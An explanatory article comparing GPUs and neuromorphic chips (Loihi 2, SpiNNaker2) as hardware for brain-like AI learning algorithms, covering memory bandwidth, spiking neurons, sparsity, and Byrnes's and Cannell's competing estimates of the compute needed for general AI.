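# Would brain-like learning algorithms run on GPUs or need neuromorphic chips, and would export controls cover those chips?

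## How GPUs and neuromorphic chips compute

Most of today's artificial intelligence runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), highly parallel chips that work fastest when they multiply large, dense matrices. In the brain, by contrast, most neurons are silent at any moment, each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, many connections form loops, and connections keep changing throughout life. Some researchers expect general AI, a system able to learn nearly anything a person can, to come from a learning algorithm that uses these principles without necessarily copying the brain neuron by neuron.

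Engineers have built neuromorphic chips with brain-like learning algorithms in mind. These chips have many small processing elements, and beside them they store synaptic weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron acts on another. They compute mainly when signals arrive. Two prominent examples are Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, designed by TU Dresden and the University of Manchester.

A brain-like learning algorithm that ran well on GPUs would need no new kind of hardware, because data centres and gaming computers all over the world already have GPUs. How many it would need is an open question. An algorithm that needed neuromorphic chips would depend on hardware that hardly anyone makes in quantity. Rules that governments wrote for GPUs, including US export controls, might not cover neuromorphic chips.

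### Matrix multiplication on a GPU

A layer of a conventional neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products to get each output. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights and needs one MAC per weight for each list. If the GPU processes several lists together, they form a matrix, and the computation becomes multiplying one matrix by another. The number of lists processed together is the batch size.

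NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes how a GPU multiplies matrices. The GPU divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads. The group moves step by step along the dimension that the two input matrices share, loading a strip of each, multiplying them, and adding the products to the tile. This is efficient because each loaded number is used in many multiplications. For a tile of 256 by 128 outputs, each position along the shared dimension requires 384 numbers and yields 32,768 multiply-accumulate operations, or about 85 per number loaded, compared with 32 for a tile of 64 by 64.

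Reuse matters because most of the data sits outside the processor. The A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 108 processors that share 40 MB of on-chip cache, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, and 80 GB of memory in separate chips, two thousand times as much. Designers split the memory this way to reduce cost. The fast memory on a logic chip usually takes six transistors per bit, while the DRAM in separate memory chips takes one transistor and a capacitor, and manufacturers make it with a different process. A large model's weights are therefore stored in DRAM and have to be moved to the processor whenever a calculation uses them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can be moved per second.

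### The bandwidth bound

Two times decide how long a calculation takes. The arithmetic takes the number of operations divided by the chip's peak operations per second, and the memory traffic takes the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A GPU can do both at once, so the longer of the two sets the pace. Dividing the operations by that longer time gives the bound:

speed ≤ the lesser of (peak operations per second) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

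The last quantity, operations per byte fetched from memory, is called arithmetic intensity. For matrix multiplication, it depends heavily on batch size, as the chapter *All About Rooflines* shows in How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. Suppose a layer has D inputs and F outputs and processes a batch of B examples. It needs 2 × B × D × F operations, since a MAC counts as two. With one byte per number, it moves BD + DF + BF bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights (DF) make up nearly all of the traffic, and the arithmetic intensity is about 2B operations per byte, because each weight fetched is used once for every example in the batch.

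A GPU that can perform 10¹⁵ low-precision operations and read 10¹² bytes from memory per second runs at its peak speed only if it performs 1,000 operations per byte. At batch size 1, with 8-bit weights, it performs two per byte, so it reaches at most 2 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.2% of its peak. For a network with 10 billion weights, fetching the weights takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 20 microseconds. With a batch of 500, the arithmetic also takes 10 milliseconds, so the GPU produces 500 results in the time it previously needed for one. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double the speed at batch size 1 but still leave 99.6% of the arithmetic capacity unused.

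These figures are close to those of NVIDIA's 2022 gaming card, the RTX 4090. The rental firm Vast.ai's page *RTX 4090* lists 0.66 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, twice that at 4 bits, and a bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second. Newer and far more expensive chips have the same imbalance. Slides from NVIDIA (2025) list 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits and up to 8 × 10¹² bytes per second for the data-centre GPU Blackwell Ultra. That is a ratio of 1,875 operations per byte, so the chip needs a batch of roughly 470 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The ratio stays high because designers can add arithmetic units more easily than bandwidth, according to course notes from the University of Washington. Engineers call this difficulty the memory wall.

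Batching requires many inputs at once, all using the same weights. A data centre serving thousands of users has enough inputs, but a single robot may not. How To Scale Your Model shows that if every input has its own matrix, the intensity stays at about 2 whatever the batch size. A calculation can also fall short of the bound. NVIDIA points out that one with too few parallel threads leaves most of the chip idle even if its arithmetic intensity is high.

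### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A unit in most conventional networks computes its output from its present input and keeps nothing afterwards. The neurons on neuromorphic chips usually do keep something. The commonest model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, maintains a running total called the membrane potential, V, which drains away a little at every time step and grows with incoming signals. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran such neurons on SpiNNaker2. Without their constant bias and their smoothing of incoming signals, the update is:

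V[t+1] = β × V[t] + Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ[t]

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential that remains after one step. The weight of the synapse from neuron j is wⱼ, and sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just sent a signal and 0 otherwise. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike, a brief all-or-nothing signal, and V returns to zero.

If β is 0.9, θ is 1, and the neuron has a single input with weight 0.4, an input spike at every step raises V to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, and the neuron fires on the third step. If the input instead spikes only every fifth step, V decays between spikes and never exceeds 0.98, so the neuron never fires. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number. Loihi's standard neuron has two of these leaky totals in sequence. Incoming weights feed a "current", the current feeds a "voltage", and the threshold applies to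 the voltage (Orchard, Frady and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2*).

Because sⱼ in the equation is either 0 or 1, the chip doesn't need to multiply by it. A neuron that doesn't spike adds nothing to the sum, so the chip can skip its synapses for that step. A spike triggers one synaptic operation at each synapse it reaches, in which the chip reads a weight and adds it to a total. (The decay by β is separate, and a chip that advances in time steps normally applies it to every neuron, whether or not a spike has arrived.) Reading the weight takes far more energy than adding it, so a designer who wants to reduce the energy of synaptic operations has to consider first where the weights are stored. In *SpikeBill*, a simulator of the resources spiking networks use, Oh and Lee (2026) estimate that fetching a weight from on-chip memory on Loihi 2 takes about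 26 times as much energy as an addition, based on the standard figure for addition, which is for an older 45-nanometre process.

### Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2

Intel announced Loihi 2 in September 2021 as a research chip, and laboratories still use it. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes experiments on a single chip. The chip's main components are 128 neuron cores, specialised circuits that each hold a group of neurons and all the synapses leading into them. Each core has 192 KB of memory and can hold up to 8,192 neurons, according to Intel's technical brief for the launch, *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*.

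A spike travels between cores as a message. When it arrives, the receiving core looks up the synapses that the spike feeds and adds their weights to the target neurons' totals for the next time step. Meanwhile, as Orchard and colleagues describe, the core updates its neurons with the totals from the previous step, and any neuron that crosses its threshold sends a spike out through the on-chip network. The cores have no common clock, so they synchronize by waiting for one another at the end of each time step. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) notes that only non-zero messages cross the network.

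Loihi 2 is more flexible than this outline suggests. Each neuron runs a short program that can add, multiply, compare and branch, so users can replace the leaky integrate-and-fire model with another. Spikes can also carry an integer of up to 32 bits, which the chip multiplies by the weights of the receiving synapses. A synaptic operation with these "graded" spikes is again a MAC.

The chip has no external DRAM, so a network too large for its on-chip memory needs more chips. That can happen well below the headline figure of 120 million synapses. Intel puts the synaptic memory at up to 128 KB per core, or about 134 million bits across 128 cores, which is roughly one bit for each of the 120 million synapses. With 8-bit weights, the same memory would hold at most 17 million synapses, unless the network's structure allowed compression.

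SpiNNaker2 takes a more general approach, running neurons as software on 152 processing elements, which are small ARM processors of the type found in microcontrollers. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) describes the design. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, July 2026) gives the full account of the finished chip.

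Each processor has 128 KB of memory for its program, its neurons and their incoming synapses. A timer wakes all the processors at the start of each time step, typically once per millisecond. Each processor takes the spikes that arrived during the previous step, uses the 32-bit identifier on each spike to find the target neurons, and adds the weights to those neurons' inputs. It then updates its neurons. If one of them fires, the processor sends the router a packet containing that neuron's identifier, but no weight or list of destinations. The router looks up the identifier in a table of about 16,000 entries and forwards copies of the packet to the processors and neighbouring chips listed in the matching entry. One packet can thus branch to reach thousands of synapses, whose weights are stored on the receiving processors.

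Neurons and synapses share the same memory, so a processor that holds more neurons has room for fewer connections per neuron. Nourse and Quinn found about 92 KB per processor available for both. At one byte per weight, 300 neurons with 300 inputs each would nearly fill it.

The makers' own papers give the following sizes.

| | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Intel 4, pre-production version | GlobalFoundries 22FDX (22 nm) |
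| Chip area | 31 mm² | 102 mm² |
| Main processing elements | 128 neuron cores | 152 ARM processors |
| Memory per element | 192 KB | 128 KB |
| External memory | none | up to 8 GB |
| Neurons per chip | up to 1 million | about 150,000 |

Papers give different specifications for Loihi 2. Scholze and colleagues list it at 7 nm and 60 mm². The 7 nm process is Intel 4, which was called "Intel 7nm" until Intel renamed its processes, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*. Intel gives 60 mm² as the area of the first Loihi, so 31 mm² is the better figure for Loihi 2. Counts of the neuron cores also range from 120 to 128. *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) attributes part of this range to different revisions of the chip.

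A neuromorphic chip keeps weights beside its processors, so it doesn't have to fetch them from distant memory as a GPU does, but only while the network fits on the chip. SpiNNaker2 shows this limit when it runs conventional networks, for which every processor also has a small block of MAC circuits. When Scholze and colleagues ran layers whose data had to come from external DRAM, at 3.2 GB per second on each of two interfaces, the transfers took up most of the time for matrix multiplication. Memory bandwidth was then the bottleneck, as it is on a GPU, but SpiNNaker2 had only a few thousandths of the bandwidth of a gaming card.

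Using a weight stored on the chip also takes time. SpiNNaker2 handles about 1.8 billion synaptic operations per second. The graphics card in the worked example fetches and uses 10¹² weights per second, more than 500 times as many, even at batch size 1, where it is least efficient. The neuromorphic chip would match the card's speed only if fewer than about one input in 500 were active at each step. However, it draws at most about two watts, while a large gaming card draws several hundred, so the faster chip can be the one that uses more energy.

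### Sparse, recurrent, event-driven, locally learning

Scholze and colleagues argue that GPUs are efficient because their workloads are large, regular and predictable, and that skipping individual operations on them often saves neither time nor energy. They designed a rival chip, so they have an interest in this claim. It may well hold for some features of the brain but not others. Four features affect the hardware most directly.

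A network is *sparse* if most of its connections, or most of its neurons' activities at a given moment, are zero. Zeros add nothing to a sum, so a chip that could find them with little time and energy could skip the calculations that involve them.

A network is *recurrent* if the output of its neurons feeds back into the same network at a later time step. Each step then depends on the previous step's result, so the chip cannot compute all the steps at once.

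A system is *event-driven* if its parts do work only when a signal reaches them. A conventional network instead computes every unit on every pass, even those whose inputs have not changed.

A network is *locally learning* if each synapse changes according to signals available at that synapse. These are mainly the activity of the two neurons it connects, and sometimes another signal such as a reward. Backpropagation, the standard way to train AI models, instead carries errors from the output back through every layer.

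A system can have one of these properties without the others, and a good result for one is not evidence about the rest. An ordinary recurrent network on a GPU can be dense, update every unit at every step and learn by backpropagation. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) makes a recurrent network sparse and runs it on Loihi 2, but does not use local learning. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, Meszaros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks on GPUs to recognise spoken digits, using a form of backpropagation, and then transferred them to Loihi 2. A network with no recurrent connections still got 88.0% of the test digits right on Loihi 2, compared with 90.9% for a recurrent one. Learning on a neuromorphic chip doesn't have to be local. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic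 platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), training ran on SpiNNaker2 and was event-driven, but the processors sent one another error signals, attached to the same kind of packets that carry spikes.

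## Does the algorithm have to copy the brain's circuit?

Programmers could implement a brain-like learning algorithm by simulating the brain's circuit, with a stored weight for each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses. Or they could work out what the circuit computes and write a program that does the same job in whatever way suits the chip. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), estimates the hardware needed for the second approach and concludes that one gaming GPU would probably be enough. Jacob Cannell, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), had estimated that early general AI would need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs, and he disputed Byrnes's estimate in comments on Byrnes's post.

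Neither of them thinks GPUs would be unable to run such an algorithm. Neuromorphic chips also don't have to run copies of brains. Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, argues that the chips are general-purpose and programmable, but notes that their computational advantage has been hard to define precisely. An algorithm "needs" a neuromorphic chip only in the sense that GPUs would be too slow or too expensive.

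### The argument for one gaming card

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, about three years after people learn how to build an AI as capable in science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a PC with a single RTX 4090 could run one at human speed. By early 2023 people had apparently bought about 130,000 of these cards, mostly for gaming PCs, so many were already in private hands regardless of export rules on new ones. His figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and he uses the brain's own computation as an upper limit.

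Byrnes starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimates, summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith estimates that spikes pass through synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second in a human brain, and allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each passage. Byrnes takes the low end of both ranges. He finds 10¹⁴ synapses better supported than 10¹⁵, and thinks one operation per passage is enough. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each synapse, the total is at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. He lists the RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, and its peak at 8-bit precision is about eight times higher.

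Open Philanthropy's summary warns that operations per second leave out memory and memory bandwidth, so Byrnes estimates those separately. He reasons from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights:

- Compression could probably shrink GPT-3 to about 100 GB.
- GPT-3 holds perhaps 100 times as much about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any one person does. A person's share would then be about 1 GB.
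- Roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores this sort of knowledge. The whole cortex would therefore hold about 10 GB.

As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which if anything seems high to him. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, 10 GB is a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

The card reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times per second. Byrnes says he has no tight argument that a hundred reads are enough, but he doubts that people consult everything they know each time they think. Someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched its whole memory several times per second, nobody would need such reminders. Most memories seem to stay inactive until another thought triggers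 them, and a program that worked this way would need to read only part of its memory.

### Calculators and game consoles

The estimate of 10¹⁴ operations is still based on one operation for every spike at every synapse, which Byrnes considers far too generous. He compares simulating the brain to simulating a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the answer by simulating how the thousands of transistors and wires in the calculator's chip interact, but that takes orders of magnitude longer. He guesses that implementing the brain's learning algorithm directly would likewise save a factor of about 100 over simulating its neurons, though he says he has no justification for the number.

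In December 2025 he added an example from a 2011 *Ars Technica* article on emulators, programs that let a PC run games written for an old console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3 GHz PC, with a thousand times the clock rate. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Some games needed patches and the picture sometimes differed by a few pixels, but a player would have recognised the game. Perfect fidelity therefore required a clock rate at least 100 times higher than recognisable emulation did.

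These examples are good evidence that the computation needed to simulate a circuit is only an upper limit on the computation needed to do its job. They are weaker evidence of how far below that limit a programmer can get, because people who write emulators know what a console is meant to do and can check the result on a screen, whereas nobody yet understands the cortex that well. Byrnes assumes that understanding when he sets up his question. He also says that if his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed one of the brain's computation-saving principles and used brute force instead.

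An emulator has to load the whole game, even though it doesn't have to copy the console's circuitry. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a program could need fewer operations than a copy of the brain's circuit, but it doesn't show how many bytes of learned material the program must keep.

Byrnes discussed what a reimplementation might look like with a commenter who works on chips for running AI models. The commenter maintained that every synapse performs a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) and that a machine would need about 68 terabytes (TB) of weights. Byrnes replied with the example of a simplified neuron whose synapses sit in clusters of ten, and which responds if all ten synapses in any one cluster receive spikes together. A program could compute this with ANDs and ORs instead of multiplication. It could also drop the neurons altogether. The brain may represent a thing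 by a random, sparse subset of a large pool of neurons, but a program could give the thing a serial number and look it up in a table.

That would save a lot of memory, but it might not suit a GPU, because table lookups read scattered addresses and do little arithmetic on the results.

### Cannell's objection

Cannell starts from the memory wall, and puts the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed at about 1,000 to 1 for GPUs of 2022. He counts any machine that computes where it stores its weights as neuromorphic. The ratio in such a machine is close to 1 to 1, so it can run at full efficiency without batching.

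In the comments, Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ as the better estimate of spikes through synapses per second, but points out that these are sparse operations. Dense hardware would have to do far more work for two reasons. Even within a local patch of cortex, at least nine in ten of the possible connections are missing, so a full matrix would have 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero. And since neurons can fire at up to about 100 times per second, the machine would have to process the whole matrix 100 times per second, although most neurons are silent at most steps. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure and about 150 times the RTX 4090's 8-bit peak. (*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* has a milder version, in which 10¹⁶ dense operations might do the same job.)

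His second point is about memory bandwidth. When the card processes only one input at a time, each operation requires about one byte of memory traffic. A model with 10¹⁴ synapses then needs 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and each card supplies 10¹², so the model needs 100 cards.

The estimate of a hundred cards is favourable to GPUs. It assumes that the cards read only the weights a spike is using at that moment, which takes 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and that they read at full speed even though those weights are scattered through memory. If the cards instead read all 10¹⁴ weights at each of the 100 steps, the traffic would be 10¹⁶ bytes per second, which would require 10,000 cards.

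A hundred cards also couldn't hold the model. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so a hundred have 2.4 TB, while 10¹⁴ weights of one byte take 100 TB. Storing them would take about 4,200 cards. At one bit per synapse, the compression Cannell assumes, storing them would still take about 520 cards, which is within his range of 100 to 1,000 GPUs. On his premises, the shortage of memory is more severe than the shortage of bandwidth.

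| | Counting stored information (Byrnes) | Counting synapses (Cannell) |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must hold | 10 GB | 100 TB, or 12.5 TB at one bit per synapse |
| Operations per second | at most 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ sparse or 10¹⁷ dense |
| Bytes fetched per second | 10¹², for 100 full reads | 10¹⁴, one per spike at a synapse |
| RTX 4090s needed for bandwidth | 1 | 100 |
| RTX 4090s needed for capacity | 1 | about 4,200, or 520 at one bit per synapse |

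### Synapses or information?

The two agree on more than the table shows. Both assume the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and both use the same bandwidth for the card. Cannell also grants that the brain's true information capacity is probably much smaller than 10¹⁴ bytes, but he denies that this makes the machine smaller, because he thinks a circuit that is efficient to run is never also a compact way to store information.

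Cannell's example is a neural network that has learned to represent a three-dimensional scene. The network takes little memory, but the computer has to use all of its weights to find the colour of a single point. A tree or lookup table of the same scene takes far more memory but finds the colour in a few steps. A balanced tree with a million entries needs about 20 steps, while the compact network needs a million or more operations. Cannell thinks the brain uses large representations that are quick to query, while language models use compact ones that need more computation. If so, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would greatly increase the computation needed.

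A GPU is unusually well suited to this trade-off. An RTX 4090 can perform about 660 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and an ordinary layer at batch size 1 uses only two of them. A program could therefore do some 300 times as much arithmetic with each byte without running slower. Using extra computation to make storage compact makes little sense for a brain, which has little energy and plenty of synapses, but much more sense for a chip with idle arithmetic units and limited memory bandwidth. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), an essay that acknowledges a large debt to Cannell, also mentions that researchers could design networks that do more computation with each weight. It adds that such research seems either more neglected than the alternative or less successful in practice.

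In Byrnes's own figures, the program performs 10¹⁴ operations and fetches 10¹² bytes per second, so it has to use each byte about a hundred times. It could do so if many of the brain's synapses were duplicates. Byrnes's one clear example is the primary visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small patches each handle a bit of the visual field and must each learn separately to detect edges. An artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere, so a GPU can use each byte it fetches many times.

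By his account, though, visual cortex makes up only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no similarly simple explanation for most of the rest. He suggests that a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses, because in the brain the synapse that stores a fact also does the calculating. Cannell, writing earlier, thinks that reusing weights across space works less well in the higher stages of perception and not at all in roughly half of the brain, including the parts that handle planning, language and symbols.

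The other possibility is that the program needs far fewer operations. Byrnes's hundredfold reduction would bring 10¹⁴ down to 10¹², which the card could manage even if it used each weight only once per fetch. His conclusion therefore requires either heavy reuse of weights or a reimplementation that needs far fewer operations, and he has shown neither for the parts of the brain that do science. Cannell's argument holds only if most synapses store distinct weights that no program could merge or do without.

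If a program copies the brain's connections, counting synapses is clearly right. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that signals cross synapses between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times per second, and treats this as the minimum communication a computer would need to simulate a brain down to its connections and firing. Cannell's 10¹⁴ lies within that range. The estimate doesn't set a minimum for a program that computes the same results another way.

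### Operations per thought

Byrnes tests Cannell's trade-off by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If the brain uses extra synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations per thought than a compact model. He estimates that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 take about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. The tenth of the cortex that does similar work performs 10¹³ operations per second on his upper estimate, or 3 × 10¹² during a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. GPT-3 would then need a tenth as many operations per thought as the brain, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

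The factor of ten is uncertain. Cannell puts the double pass at 8 × 10¹¹ operations, which reduces the factor to about four. If the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, the low end of Byrnes's range, the thought takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations and the brain uses fewer than GPT-3. The comparison also treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thinking, which Byrnes himself calls vague. Still, even a rough tie counts somewhat against the idea that the brain's bulky storage saves a great deal of computation.

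Cannell's better explanation for the tie is that the brain has to learn from little data. Its language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed, or less, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because experience is scarce and synapses are easy to add. An AI that had to learn as quickly from as little data would also need a large network, even if a small one could hold everything it had learned. Byrnes called this argument coherent but thought it mostly wrong.

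### The corrections of 2024

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to his post. The first came from a reader who reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text alone would take perhaps 3 GB after compression, and possibly much more, since Peek also memorised phone books, which compress poorly. He now doubts 10 GB as an upper limit and is more comfortable with 100 GB.

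He says his estimates had enough slack to absorb the change. That seems fair for bandwidth. The card could read the full memory 10 times per second instead of 100, or three times during a 0.3-second thought, and fewer reads would be enough if most memories are dormant. But the new upper limit of 100 GB doesn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, or in the 16 GB his original argument assumed. The PC could keep dormant memories in its main memory and move them to the card when needed, but the slower connection between the two would then limit how often the AI could change the subject. The owner could instead buy five gaming cards, still far fewer than Cannell's hundreds or thousands, which would hold everything and could together read it 50 times per second.

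The second correction matters more for the choice of hardware. Byrnes had not distinguished between the useful information in a memory and its capacity. He now thinks a learner needs spare capacity because it keeps track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. After training, an engineer can discard the ideas that failed and compress the rest, which is why it often works better to train a large model and shrink it than to train a small one. But Byrnes also regards continual learning as essential to general AI, and a machine that has to keep learning can't discard its spare capacity.

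Byrnes answers that this large store matters for less than 1% of the spikes passing through synapses. For the other 99%, the program could consult a much smaller, compressed model of its beliefs. But suppose the large store is as big as Cannell thinks, with one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. It would then fill 100 TB. Reading one byte for 1% of 10¹⁴ spikes per second would take 10¹² bytes per second, which is the card's entire bandwidth, leaving none for writing back changed weights. One card would be enough only if the spare capacity were thousands of times smaller than the number of synapses, and the argument from stored facts doesn't establish that. Byrnes acknowledges that memory bandwidth might prove to be a huge constraint, though he expects researchers to find ways around it.

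Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further and guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train such an AI from scratch as well as to run it. He doesn't defend the figure there but refers readers to the 2023 post, which deals mainly with running an already trained AI, where the case for counting only stored information is strongest.

### Does the energy matter?

Byrnes thinks low energy use, which neuromorphic engineers usually present as the main attraction of their chips, hardly matters here. A brain uses about 20 watts. A machine that used 1,000 times as much would draw 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $2 per hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

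Electricity would also be cheap across much of Cannell's range. At 400 watts per card, a hundred cards would cost $4 per hour to power, and the 520 that could store one bit per synapse about $21. Only the 4,200 cards needed to store a full byte per synapse would be expensive, at nearly $170 per hour, and many copies of the AI could share the weights and split that cost. Power consumption alone is therefore unlikely to force a move to neuromorphic chips for an AI that does a scientist's work in a data centre. It could for a robot that has to carry its own power supply, because no battery of a practical size would deliver 20 kilowatts for long.

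### An algorithm refitted to the chip

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* argues, with some deliberate overstatement, that brains and deep learning systems use the same basic principles and look different mainly because their hardware differs. Brains have little energy, so they use sparse connections and go over a problem repeatedly with the same neurons. GPUs have energy to spare but work best with dense matrices, so engineers replace repetition with many layers, and sparse wiring with full matrices that include many useless weights. If this is right, a brain-like algorithm could run on GPUs in a form that nobody would recognise from neuroscience. The essay suggests one exception, which is that brains have to learn continuously from a single stream of experience, and this may have led to real differences in the algorithm.

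Cannell describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a refitting of this kind. During training, it processes about a thousand moments of a text in parallel, which gives the GPU the large matrices it needs but gives up most of the recurrence found in brains. He expects general AI to need more recurrence, and thinks it could be reached through either new methods for running large networks on GPUs or more neuromorphic hardware. In a footnote, he says he believes he has found such a method and hopes to finish it before neuromorphic computers arrive.

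Counting synapses doesn't favour today's neuromorphic chips either. A Loihi 2 chip holds at most 17 million 8-bit weights, so a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about six million chips, compared with 4,200 gaming cards. Byrnes's 10 GB would need about 600 chips. Cannell himself says that neuromorphic hardware will generally have to store synapses more cheaply than ordinary memory does before it can win.

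The Thousand Brains group, which is trying to build AI on the brain's principles, runs its architecture on many ordinary CPUs (the general-purpose processors found in every computer) in parallel, rather than on GPUs or neuromorphic chips. A member of its community explains in the forum thread *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins* that GPUs suit conventional networks but not this architecture, which uses only a tiny subset of its weights for each input. The group hopes to work with designers of specialised hardware later.

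## Sparsity: when skipping zeros saves time

A brain-like network has sparse connections and sparse activity. By Cannell's figures, only about one in a thousand entries in the full weight matrix affects the result of a given step. How well a GPU could run such a network depends largely on whether it can skip the rest.

A programmer can leave missing connections out of memory altogether, because they are missing for every input. Different neurons are silent for different inputs, so the chip has to find the silent ones at every step and keep all their weights in memory in case the next input needs them. Conventional networks can have both kinds of sparsity. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes pruning, in which engineers set a network's least useful weights to zero, and activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces every negative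 output with zero.

Whether skipping zeros saves time also depends on their pattern. If they fill whole blocks of the matrix, the remaining weights form smaller dense matrices, which a GPU can multiply efficiently. If they are scattered irregularly, as missing synapses and silent neurons usually are, skipping them can take longer than multiplying by them.

### Why irregular zeros slow a GPU down

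In a dense matrix, a weight's position in memory shows which input it belongs to. If the zeros aren't stored, each remaining weight needs an index. One common format stores a 32-bit column number with every non-zero weight. For 16-bit weights this triples the memory per weight, so a matrix with half its weights set to zero takes up 50% more memory in this format than in the dense one.

Scattered reads also waste bandwidth. GPUs read memory in transactions of 128 bytes (Macko and Boža 2025, *MACKO*), so a program that needs only one byte from a transaction still loads the other 127.

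A GPU also runs its threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If only some threads in a group have a zero input, they wait for the others, and the group saves no time. *Celty* (Yin and Panda, 2026) avoids this by giving all 32 threads the same input, so the whole group either does the work or skips it. With irregular connections, however, the products belong to scattered outputs, and threads that write to the same part of on-chip memory have to take turns. These collisions and the decoding of compressed indices accounted for up to 40% of the running time.

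A neuromorphic core also has to look up which neurons a spike reaches, but it does so in its own small memory, where a short read from an arbitrary address wastes much less than on a GPU.

### The break-even point

Suppose a GPU processes one input at a time, stores one byte per weight, and reads 10¹² bytes per second. A dense layer needs one byte per MAC, so the GPU performs 10¹² MACs per second, including those that involve zeros. A sparse program reads five bytes per active synapse, one for the weight and four for its index, and scattered reads might raise that to eight. It handles 1.25 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹¹ active synapses per second, so it finishes sooner than the dense program only if the step uses less than about 12 to 20% of the matrix. If a brain-like network uses 0.1%, the sparse program would run it more than 100 times as fast.

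Shorter indices move the break-even point up. If scattered reads cost nothing extra, it is:

break-even share = bits per weight ÷ (bits per weight + bits per index)

With 8-bit weights and 32-bit indices, the break-even share of non-zero weights is 20%. Macko and Boža store only the gap between one non-zero weight and the next, in 4 bits, and insert an extra zero wherever the gap is too long. This raises the break-even share to 67% for 8-bit weights and 80% for 16-bit weights, or 78% for 16-bit weights once the inserted zeros are counted. The GPU has to add up the gaps to recover each position, but at batch size 1 it has idle arithmetic capacity to do so. In their measurements with 16-bit weights on gaming cards, the program matched dense multiplication once 20 to 30% of the weights were zero, which is close to the formula. The figure of 12 to 20% therefore applies only to formats that store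 positions less compactly.

Sparse activity can be even easier for a GPU to exploit. If the connections are dense, all the weights leading out of a neuron can be stored side by side in memory. The GPU checks whether the neuron is active, then reads or skips the whole block, and needs no index for each weight.

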